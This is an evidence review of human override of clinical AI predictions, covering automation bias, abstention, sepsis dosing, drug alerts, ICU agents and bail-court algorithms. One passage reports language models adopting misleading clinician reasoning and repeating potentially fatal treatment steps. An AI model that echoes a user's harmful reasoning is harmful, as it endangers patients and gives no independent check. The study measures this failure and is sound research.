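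A hospital can measure a system's accuracy fairly by running it silently before launch, as St. Michael's did, and recording staff predictions at the same time. Once staff start responding to the alerts, the hospital needs to compare patients' outcomes with those of similar patients whose staff receive no alerts. A drop in the share of correct warnings is not enough reason to let clinicians cancel warnings.

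## What clinicians do when shown a wrong AI prediction

The doctors and nurses in Philadelphia, Toronto and Leuven made their predictions without seeing an algorithm's prediction. In ordinary use, clinicians see the algorithm's output before deciding, and may go along with it when they would otherwise have disagreed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output when one would have judged better alone, removes the disagreements that make overrides worthwhile.

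### Wrong predictions about respiratory failure

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them attendings in hospital medicine. Each clinician read nine written cases from a set of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, so clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true diagnoses.

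This evidence concerns diagnosis and treatment rather than prediction of death, but the reviewer is in much the same position. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the condition was likely.

All the clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that sometimes abstained, meaning it withheld a prediction and left the decision to the clinician. In this version, the clinician saw "the model defers to you" for one condition but still saw scores for the others.

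The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They selected 28 of the AI's 135 predictions. About 25 were wrong, and three were right, included because a real system would sometimes withhold good predictions too. A hospital could not choose this way because it would not yet know the diagnosis. A real system has to rely on signs such as its own uncertainty, so it will still show some wrong predictions made with high confidence. The experiment therefore tested how clinicians respond when an AI withholds a prediction, not how well an AI can decide which predictions to withhold.

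For the 28 selected predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, if the patient lacked the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, if the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so the rows are not exactly consistent with each other. Seeing predictions that were nearly always wrong lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, a net loss of about one in five of the decisions they would have got right alone. Both kinds of error became more common.

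### What abstention repaired

Abstention is attractive because it performs well in simulations. For example, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that an AI that read chest X-rays first and passed the uncertain ones to doctors would do better than either the AI or the doctors alone. Simulations like this assume that a doctor who knows the AI has abstained will decide as if there were no AI.

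In the experiment, when the AI abstained, unnecessary treatment returned to its normal rate, but missed treatment stayed 11 points above the rate without AI. Showing the wrong predictions had raised missed treatment by about as much, so abstention did not make this problem worse, but it did not fix it either.

How much abstention helped depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that 100 patients have a condition and 100 do not. With the rates in the table, the totals are:

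| Errors | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds count equally | 71 | 96 | 83 |
| A missed treatment counts four times | 164 | 219 | 209 |

Abstention undoes about half the damage if the two errors are equally bad, but less than a fifth if a missed treatment is four times as bad as the other error. Jabbour and colleagues think missed treatment may well be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

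One suggested explanation is that when the AI showed no score for a condition, clinicians took this to mean that the condition was absent, even though everyone in the abstention group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Another is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. A weakness of the first explanation is that clinicians who read a missing score as "no" should also have given less unnecessary treatment than they did without AI, and overall they did not.

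The order of the cases may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first and tired or hurried clinicians could have missed more treatments later in the survey with or without an AI. Random assignment makes the two AI groups comparable, but it does not remove this possible order effect from comparisons with the first three cases. The survey was also a 20-minute online task with no real patients, and clinicians might check an AI more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone.

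The extra missed treatments occurred mainly among clinicians who were new to such tools. With abstention, their rate of missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, while the rate among experienced users rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians. The survey asked whether people had used "a clinical decision support tool", which could include ordinary drug alerts, so some of the experienced group may never have used anything like this AI.

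Clinicians with longer training lost less accuracy when shown wrong predictions. Physicians lost 10 points, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, lost 18. Abstention restored 13 points for the second group but only 2 for the physicians. Only six participants were residents or fellows, too few to compare junior doctors with attendings.

### Explanations did not prevent the damage

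Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, on the theory that a doctor who sees why an AI reached its answer can spot a bad reason. The same group had tested this earlier in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). They showed each of 457 clinicians some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray.

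Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of conditions correctly without AI. Seeing a biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with explanations. The 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some explanations made the bias fairly obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

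When shown without explanations, the standard model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points. By these figures, a hospital that showed its clinicians a mixture of the two models' predictions would lower their overall accuracy if more than a fifth of the predictions came from the biased model (2.9 ÷ 14.2). An AI that usually helps can therefore still reduce overall accuracy if it fails badly for a sizable group of patients.

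### Four responses to sepsis advice

In sepsis, doctors often have to choose between fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, so a reviewer cannot check an AI's advice against a correct answer. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for four patients from hospital records. The clinicians treated one patient without AI and three with advice from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that learned from past patients which doses tended to precede survival. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

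The clinicians responded in four ways:

| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let the advice affect a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts, such as one drug or its timing, and rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice or set it aside completely |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

The advice had no apparent effect on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI, and clinicians changed their plan to match it fully in only 12. Some objected to the doses, and one compared the model's 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven clinicians mentioned bedside checks that the AI lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to predict the response to fluids. Information from these checks would be a good reason to override the AI at a real bedside, but nobody could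 do them in the study, so the clinicians who ignored the advice lacked the information that would best have justified ignoring it.

Negotiating over a treatment recommendation is like adjusting a predicted risk instead of replacing it, but more dangerous. The midpoint between a 40% and a 60% risk is a reasonable estimate, but combining halves of two treatment plans may produce one that nobody would recommend. The results hint at this. Clinicians made the attendings' usual choice in 63% of decisions without AI and 50% with it, but only six of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that choice fully matched the AI. The differences were not statistically significant, and nobody knows which treatments were best.

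When the interface showed which measurements had influenced the AI, clinicians rated its advice as more useful and said it gave them more confidence, but they did not follow it more often. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which 86 ICU doctors prescribed the same two drugs for written sepsis cases. Seeing the AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour, and seeing advice with an explanation shifted them by 85 mL. How useful a doctor found the explanations did not predict whether the doctor followed the advice.

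Experience made almost no difference either. It was unrelated to how closely doctors followed the AI's fluid doses. For vasopressors, more experienced doctors followed the AI's doses very slightly more closely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experience made doctors more independent.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

Because sepsis has no agreed best dose, the clearest test uses advice that most specialists would consider dangerous. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a simulated ICU with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 ICU doctors assessed six patients and chose doses before seeing advice that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. Four recommendations were safe, and two called for extreme underdoses or overdoses. The doctors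 then said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92%, but that figure includes cases where doctors only asked for a senior opinion. Asking would probably have prevented the dose in a well-staffed hospital, but not necessarily at night.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, far more than a hospital should tolerate. If only 5% were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe recommendations in every 1,000, so about seven in eight of their interventions would be against safe advice. This could still be worthwhile, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose will usually prescribe another reasonable one, while an extreme dose can kill. At these rates, intervening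 would prevent more harm than it causes if an unsafe dose does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as the loss of a safe recommendation.

Seniority had little effect on whether doctors stopped unsafe advice. The reported rates were 79% for doctors with less than five years in intensive care and 83% for the rest, and the difference was not significant. These rates do not quite fit the overall figure of 83%. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%). When the researchers counted these requests as successes, juniors did as well as seniors, at 94% and 91%. A junior doctor may therefore be an adequate reviewer if a senior colleague is available to consult.

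A colleague who trusts the machine can evidently also persuade a doctor to reverse a correct override. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, first decided to stop the unsafe advice and then let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

### Drug alerts and the habit of overriding

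Prescribing software displays drug-safety alerts about allergies, interactions and doses, and the danger is that clinicians dismiss nearly all of them. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range in 23 studies.

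These rates don't establish that doctors resist automation bias or that they recklessly ignore warnings, because the right override rate depends on how many alerts deserve attention. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all of them without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher among all alerts.

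Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, 70 of them important, and each overrides 900. The first pays no attention to the content and dismisses 63 of the important alerts. The second reads them and dismisses only 10 important ones. Their override rates are identical and their shares of correct overrides are similar, at 93% and 99%, but the first doctor has dismissed more than six times as many important alerts.

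In one ICU study in Poly and colleagues' review, the override rate was a poor guide to whether overrides were appropriate. Staff overrode 97.1% of alerts about kidney function, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. Staff overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but reviewers judged just 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. All five studies in the review that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

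Recorded reasons are only of limited use in telling good overrides from bad ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. On the wards, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered, too many for most doctors to have considered each one properly.

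Clinicians can also accept an AI's advice without thinking. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations out of habit. They note that a clinician may override a recommendation because of knowledge about the patient that the AI lacks, a real disagreement, lack of time, a hospital rule or lack of the skill to carry it out. Only the first two reasons suggest that the AI may be wrong. Their framework comes from a company that works in this area, and they have not yet reported tests of it.

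### Why an accurate reviewer can miss the error

To correct an algorithm, a doctor must reach a good answer and keep it after seeing a different one. In the simulated ICU, doctors changed their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each doctor moved from the original dose toward the AI's, as a fraction from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

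Moving the same fraction of the way toward an algorithm's prediction causes a larger error when the prediction is further from the truth. Suppose a doctor correctly puts a patient's risk of death at 60%, and people typically move a fifth of the way toward the prediction. If the algorithm predicts 50%, the doctor ends up at 58%. If it wrongly predicts 10%, the doctor may reject that figure and still end up at 50%. Someone counting overrides would record this as a successful correction, even though seeing the prediction made the doctor's estimate worse. In the simulation, however, the doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion.

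Reviewers may also notice errors without investigating them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but not clearly more at its explanations. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often either. The group was too small to rule out a modest increase. Still, the doctors may have rejected unsafe doses mainly because these were far from the doses they had just chosen.

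Clinicians can spot extreme errors much more easily than plausible ones. A huge dose of a vasopressor looks wrong immediately, but a score of 70 for pneumonia in a breathless patient does not. This could be one reason doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, while clinicians who saw wrong predictions about respiratory failure made correct decisions only half the time. The doctors in the dosing study had also committed to a dose before seeing the advice, and they knew the AI was untested at the bedside. In a skin diagnosis study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

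Deferring to the AI when unsure is another sensible habit that can fail. The three clinicians in the "consider" group followed the sepsis advice when they were uncertain and dismissed it when they were confident. This works if the AI is reliable on the cases doctors find hard, but otherwise they defer to it where they are least able to recognize a mistake. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar attitude among five clinicians, who doubted AI for routine steps in sepsis care but were more open to it for complex ones.

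For these reasons, comparing separate predictions by doctors and an algorithm can overestimate how many errors a review will correct. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the algorithm was wrong about 200, and the reviewer judging alone was right about 90 of those. If seeing the algorithm's answer makes the reviewer lose about a fifth of those correct judgments, as in the respiratory failure experiment, about 73 remain. The number of patients both get wrong then rises from 110 to 127.

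## Intensive care doctors compared with the AI systems of 2026

The usual reason for overriding a severity score is that the doctor knows something it leaves out, such as a scan result or how the patient fell ill. AI systems can now read both, because doctors write down the patient's history and radiologists describe each scan in a report. Three studies from 2026 compared clinicians with newer AI, and in one the AI read histories and scan reports.

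### An agent that reads the chart

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested Decision2Care, an AI agent that works through a patient's records step by step. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each option on a list, such as the records it could open next, and fixed rules carry out the most probable one. When the agent stops reading, the model estimates the patient's probability of death.

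The researchers could follow how the predicted risk of death within 30 days changed from one record to the next. For a woman of about 61 with a brain hemorrhage, who died, the risk started at 55% and rose to 79% with her CT report, which described several areas of bleeding and brain tissue starting to shift under pressure. For a man of about 52 with the same diagnosis, who survived, it started at 60% and fell to 8% with the record that he was awake, oriented and obeying commands.

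In intensive care, the agent's predictions after 12 hours clearly beat severity scores calculated after 24 hours for two of eight conditions. The AUC was 0.87 for brain hemorrhage, against 0.71 for SAPS II, and 0.87 for traumatic brain injury, against 0.76. For the other six, including sepsis and pneumonia, the differences could have been due to chance. Reading more of the chart therefore seems to help most with brain injuries, where scans and repeated neurological checks strongly predict the outcome. But doctors often withdraw life support early after a brain hemorrhage, so the agent may partly be predicting their decisions.

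### Three clinicians and 72 patients

Bao and colleagues also asked three ICU clinicians to predict the outcomes of 72 patients from the records available eight hours after arrival in the emergency department. Two were board-certified anesthesiologists and one was a resident. None had worked exclusively in intensive care for more than two and a half years, so the study did not compare the agent with experienced attendings. The clinicians could read every record available to the agent, a median of 124 per patient, of which the agent had read about half.

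The researchers chose extra cases that the agent had got wrong. It had wrongly predicted whether the patient would be alive at 90 days in 33 of the 72 cases (46%), compared with 26% of the 8,570 cases in the full cohorts. To estimate performance on ordinary patients, the researchers weighted each case by the number of similar patients it represented.

| AUC | 30 days, 72 cases | 30 days, reweighted | 90 days, 72 cases | 90 days, reweighted |
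|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Clinician 2 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Clinician 3 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Agent | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

After reweighting, the agent was within the clinicians' range at both 30 and 90 days, but a few cases carry most of the weight, so these figures are only about as precise as results from 15 equally weighted patients. The average of the three clinicians' estimates did slightly better than the agent, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. The confidence intervals are consistent with a true lead for the clinicians of 0.11 at 30 days and 0.15 at 90 days, or with the agent being slightly ahead.

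The unweighted results suggest that the agent and the clinicians did poorly on the same patients. The researchers selected cases based on the agent's mistakes, but the clinicians' AUCs were also much lower on those cases. If the clinicians' mistakes had been unrelated to the agent's, the selection should have had little effect on their AUCs.

### How much an override could recover

In 20 of the agent's 33 errors at 90 days, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too, and in 10 of those all three were wrong. The clinicians' published accuracy implies that 80 of their 216 predictions (37%) were wrong. Combining these figures gives a range for how often they were wrong when the agent was right and when it was wrong:

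| | Agent right (39 patients) | Agent wrong (33 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' predictions | 117 | 99 |
| Wrong predictions | 17–30 (15–26%) | 50–63 (51–64%) |

With unrelated errors, both percentages would have been about 37%.

An override can correct an error only if the reviewer has the right answer. On average, these clinicians had the right answer for 36% to 49% of the agent's errors. In the full cohorts, the agent was wrong about 262 of every 1,000 patients. If the same pattern held for those errors, a typical clinician who overrode the agent only when it was wrong would correct 95 to 130 of them, raising accuracy from 74% to between 83% and 87%. None of the three clinicians would have the right answer for about 80 of the 262 errors.

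No real reviewer knows exactly when to override the agent. A clinician who did so at every disagreement would also change 107 to 189 of its 738 correct predictions to wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to between 68% and 73%. In the 72 selected cases, the same policy would have looked successful, because the clinicians were right about 43, 52 and 41 patients and the agent was right about 39. The way these cases were selected made the agent look worse than it usually is. Case reviews that examine only an algorithm's failures would exaggerate the value of overrides in the same way.

 

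The estimate for the full cohorts is rough, because the 72 cases also included extra deaths (56% of patients, compared with 24%).

Some shared errors are bad luck that review cannot correct, because a few low-risk patients die however good the predictions are. Others occur because the records are misleading, and a reviewer with better information could correct those errors. The study cannot show how many errors were of each kind.

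After making their own predictions, the clinicians saw which records the agent had read and what it had predicted, but not the outcome. They rated its prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews (84%). This is limited support for the agent, because the lowest rating that counted was "defensible, I would differ". The agent's 33 wrong predictions received 99 of the reviews. Only 34 reviews in total were unfavorable, so the clinicians rated a wrong prediction as defensible or better at least 65 times. Clinician 2, who predicted best, was the strictest, rating 69% of the agent's predictions as defensible or better, compared with 93% and 90% for the others.

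Checking whether the agent missed a record may be more useful. The clinicians found that it had left an essential record unread in 27% of reviews for sepsis and 33% for acute kidney injury, but in only 3% for the other six conditions. A reviewer with limited time could start with the unread records of patients with those two conditions.

### Twenty patients, four questions

*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians do better when they can see a model's predictions. The model, MDS-ICU, uses vital signs, blood tests, procedures and a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. It does not use notes, scans or information about the patient's current drugs.

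Four clinicians with ICU expertise each judged 20 patients. They answered yes or no on whether each patient would die during the hospital stay, and whether within 24 hours the patient would receive vasopressors, be on a ventilator or have poor kidney function. They first answered using the same data as the model, then revised their answers after seeing its percentages.

The researchers compared each clinician's answers with the model's ROC curve, which plots the share of events the model catches against its rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. A clinician above the curve caught more events than the model would at the same false-alarm rate. Four clinicians and four questions gave 16 comparisons:

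| | Above the curve | About equal | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 2 (12.5%) | 5 | 9 |
| Clinicians shown the model's output | 6 (37.5%) | 5 | 5 |

The rise from 12.5% to 37.5% is a change in four comparisons, all based on the same 20 patients. López Alcaraz and colleagues also measured improvement with the Youden index (the share of events caught minus the share of other patients wrongly flagged), which rose by an average of 0.12. With so few patients, changing one answer moves the index by roughly 0.08 to 0.14, so the average gain was about one more correct answer per clinician on each question. Two of the four clinicians accounted for nearly all of the gain.

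No comparison group looked at the cases a second time without the model, so some of the gain could also have come from the second look. The model's output did not always help. The clinician who did best on vasopressors scored 0.89 alone and 0.78 after seeing it, a difference of one patient.

The answers to the questions about vasopressors and ventilation are scored against what the patient's own doctors did next. A clinician who would reasonably have treated the patient differently is marked wrong, while a model trained on that hospital's records can learn how its doctors usually treat patients. So a disagreement about treatment is weaker evidence of human error than a disagreement about death.

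### Students, residents and attendings on the same cases

A third study included people at different levels of training. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built GITO, a system that forecasts a patient's vital signs. They used its forecasts to predict whether patients coming off a ventilator would need one again within six hours.

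Three attendings, three residents and three medical students made this prediction for 205 patients, once alone and once with GITO's risk estimate and an explanation. Six of the nine worked alone first, and the other three used GITO first. Their average accuracy was 59.5% alone and 73.2% with GITO. The students averaged 58.7% and 73.4%, which implies about 60% and 73% for the six doctors. The doctors and students were thus almost equally accurate on average, though attendings and residents may have differed from each other.

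Participants had little chance to use their experience. The materials gave basic details such as age and diagnosis, along with vital signs from the previous 12 hours. Attendings could not watch the patient breathe or check whether the patient could cough, and years of practice might have helped with those assessments.

GITO alone was right 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than the people using it. Zhang and colleagues note that students sometimes overrode its correct predictions. Accuracy alone hides a benefit, however. The published results imply these approximate counts:

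| | Re-intubations caught, of 89 | False alarms | Errors, miss = 1 | Errors, miss = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 73 | 67 | 83 | 131 |
| GITO alone | 64 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| Participants with GITO | 80 | 46 | 55 | 82 |

Participants using GITO caught 16 more re-intubations than GITO alone, but also raised 21 more false alarms. This trade-off is worthwhile if a missed re-intubation is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and the researchers regard a miss as the more dangerous error. A hospital might get some of the same benefit without a reviewer by lowering the risk at which GITO raises an alarm.

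These counts are uncertain because the paper reports both that 67 of the 205 patients needed the ventilator again and that 43% did, which would be about 89. The table uses 89 because that fits GITO's reported results. The paper also describes dividing patients into training and test groups but calls all 205 the test cohort. If GITO was trained on some of them, its reported accuracy is too high.

With GITO, participants took about 15 seconds per patient instead of a minute. The researchers argue that participants corrected their own mistakes rather than just accepting the output. But fifteen seconds leaves little time for checking, and automation bias would produce the same improvement whenever GITO was right. Only the cases GITO got wrong could distinguish the two explanations.

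### Doctors' opinions among the AI's inputs

Overriding an algorithm's prediction, or combining it with a doctor's, works best when the doctor and the algorithm make different mistakes. An AI that reads the chart is likely to make more of the same mistakes as doctors, because much of the chart records what doctors already think.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's warning can depend on a doctor having already become suspicious. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis may order blood cultures, and the order appears in the record before any result does. Patients with such orders have sepsis more often than others, so a model can learn to raise its risk estimate because of the order alone. Ordinary checks for data errors will not find a problem, because the order was already in the record when the model made its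 prediction.

The article cites an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. In a similar test, the AUC of an updated version barely changed, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so a model does not have to rely on signs that staff already suspect sepsis. However, the two tests used different signs of suspicion, and staff's undocumented worries could have influenced the records even earlier.

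If a model responds to a doctor's orders, a doctor who takes its warning as confirmation counts the same suspicion twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of sepsis and the doctor's suspicion multiplies the odds by six, which raises the risk to 40%. If the model's alarm also has a likelihood ratio of six, but only because the model responds to the doctor's order, the risk is still 40%. Treating the alarm as independent evidence would give 80%. An equally serious error can occur when the doctor misses the signs and orders nothing. The model may then give a low risk because nothing was ordered, and the doctor may find the low score reassuring.

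Scan reports also contain opinions. In a separate test of diagnosis, Bao and colleagues found that Decision2Care gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence for four of 546 emergency admissions, and they traced each error to a single imaging report. One patient's recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that diagnosis. After the researchers removed the misleading reports, the agent diagnosed three of the four cases correctly. A reviewer who read only the same report could easily repeat the mistake, but one who looked at the scan might catch it.

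Clinicians can also influence an AI directly by telling it what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published case records to 21 versions of eight language models. Each version first suggested diagnoses from the case alone. It was then also given a clinician's reasoning and told to do its own analysis.

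The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given reasoning from an expert whose list contained it, and 5.4 points less often when given misleading reasoning that left it out. The decrease is smaller but matters more to a clinician, because it occurs when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and most needs an independent opinion. A clinician gains little when an AI repeats a diagnosis already on the clinician's list.

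Misleading reasoning lowered GPT-4o's rate by 29.8 points but had no measurable effect on Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The misleading reasoning also included bad next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at that setting. Lopez and colleagues found that running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps it recommended in more than half of the runs cut the average rate across models from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped. The study used diagnostic puzzles rather than predictions of death in intensive care, and newer models may be less affected by misleading input.

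### What the records still leave out

In all three comparisons of 2026, the clinicians worked from records without seeing the patients. The studies therefore tested whether AI can interpret recorded information as well as clinicians can. Decision2Care apparently can, though the sample was small. The studies did not test the older finding that bedside staff have information the algorithm lacks. The bedside staff in Philadelphia improved on a statistical model, but that model did not use the whole chart.

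A doctor at the bedside can still see how hard a patient is working to breathe, notice a change that nobody has written down, and ask the family how the patient lived before the illness. The doctor may also know which treatment the team plans to start or stop. Even recorded facts can arrive late. Yang and colleagues point out that hours may pass between taking a sample and showing its result. Data can also go missing on the way to the AI, as in eight of the 72 Decision2Care cases, where a formatting error removed the numbers from laboratory results that the clinicians could see.

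Decision2Care read only about half of the available records, so a doctor who knows an important fact from an unread note has good reason to adjust its prediction. If the agent has already read the note, the same adjustment would count the fact twice. A reviewer can check the agent's log to see whether it read the note.

Researchers could measure how much examining a patient improves doctors' predictions by asking the same doctors to estimate the risk as a percentage twice, first from the records alone and then after the examination. The improvement might be small, as it seems to have been for the emergency residents in Mashhad.

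## Designs for human review of AI predictions

A hospital that lets clinicians correct an AI's predictions also has to decide how they should do it, because the same doctor can improve predictions under one procedure and make them worse under another. Hospitals, courts and researchers have mainly used or proposed six procedures:

| Design | Procedure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | The reviewer sees the AI's prediction, then keeps or replaces it | A little time for each case |
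| Override with grounds | The reviewer sees the prediction, but may replace it only by stating high confidence or naming a fact the AI lacks | Writing reasons, and having someone check them |
| Human first | The reviewer records a prediction, sees the AI's, then makes a final one | A full judgment of every case |
| Blend | The reviewer records a prediction, and a formula combines it with the AI's | A full judgment of every case, plus past cases to set the weights |
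| Second reviewer | The reviewer and the AI predict separately, and another person settles large disagreements | A second person's time, and delay |
| One-way override | The reviewer may change predictions in one direction only, such as adding warnings but not canceling them | Correct overrides in the other direction |

### Free override in experiments

Researchers have studied free override far more than the other designs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis reports Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which makes experiments with different scales comparable.

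People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows the contrast well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

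| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | At least one right, if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the accuracy of someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the AI. Participants achieved most of the possible gain in accuracy on the bird task but were less accurate than the AI on the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

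The evidence for the average loss is weaker than the evidence for the split. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The benchmark is also slightly too demanding, because the better of two measured scores is often inflated by chance.

Newer AI has not removed the loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the first meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the update provides little evidence about severity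 scores.

### Free override by bail judges

The most detailed evidence from real decisions comes from a bail court in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges decide whether to release defendants until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, although the law allowed them to consider only that risk. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, detaining 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

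A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

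The successful judges were similar to the others in age, politics, experience and leniency. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. The one notable difference in background was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

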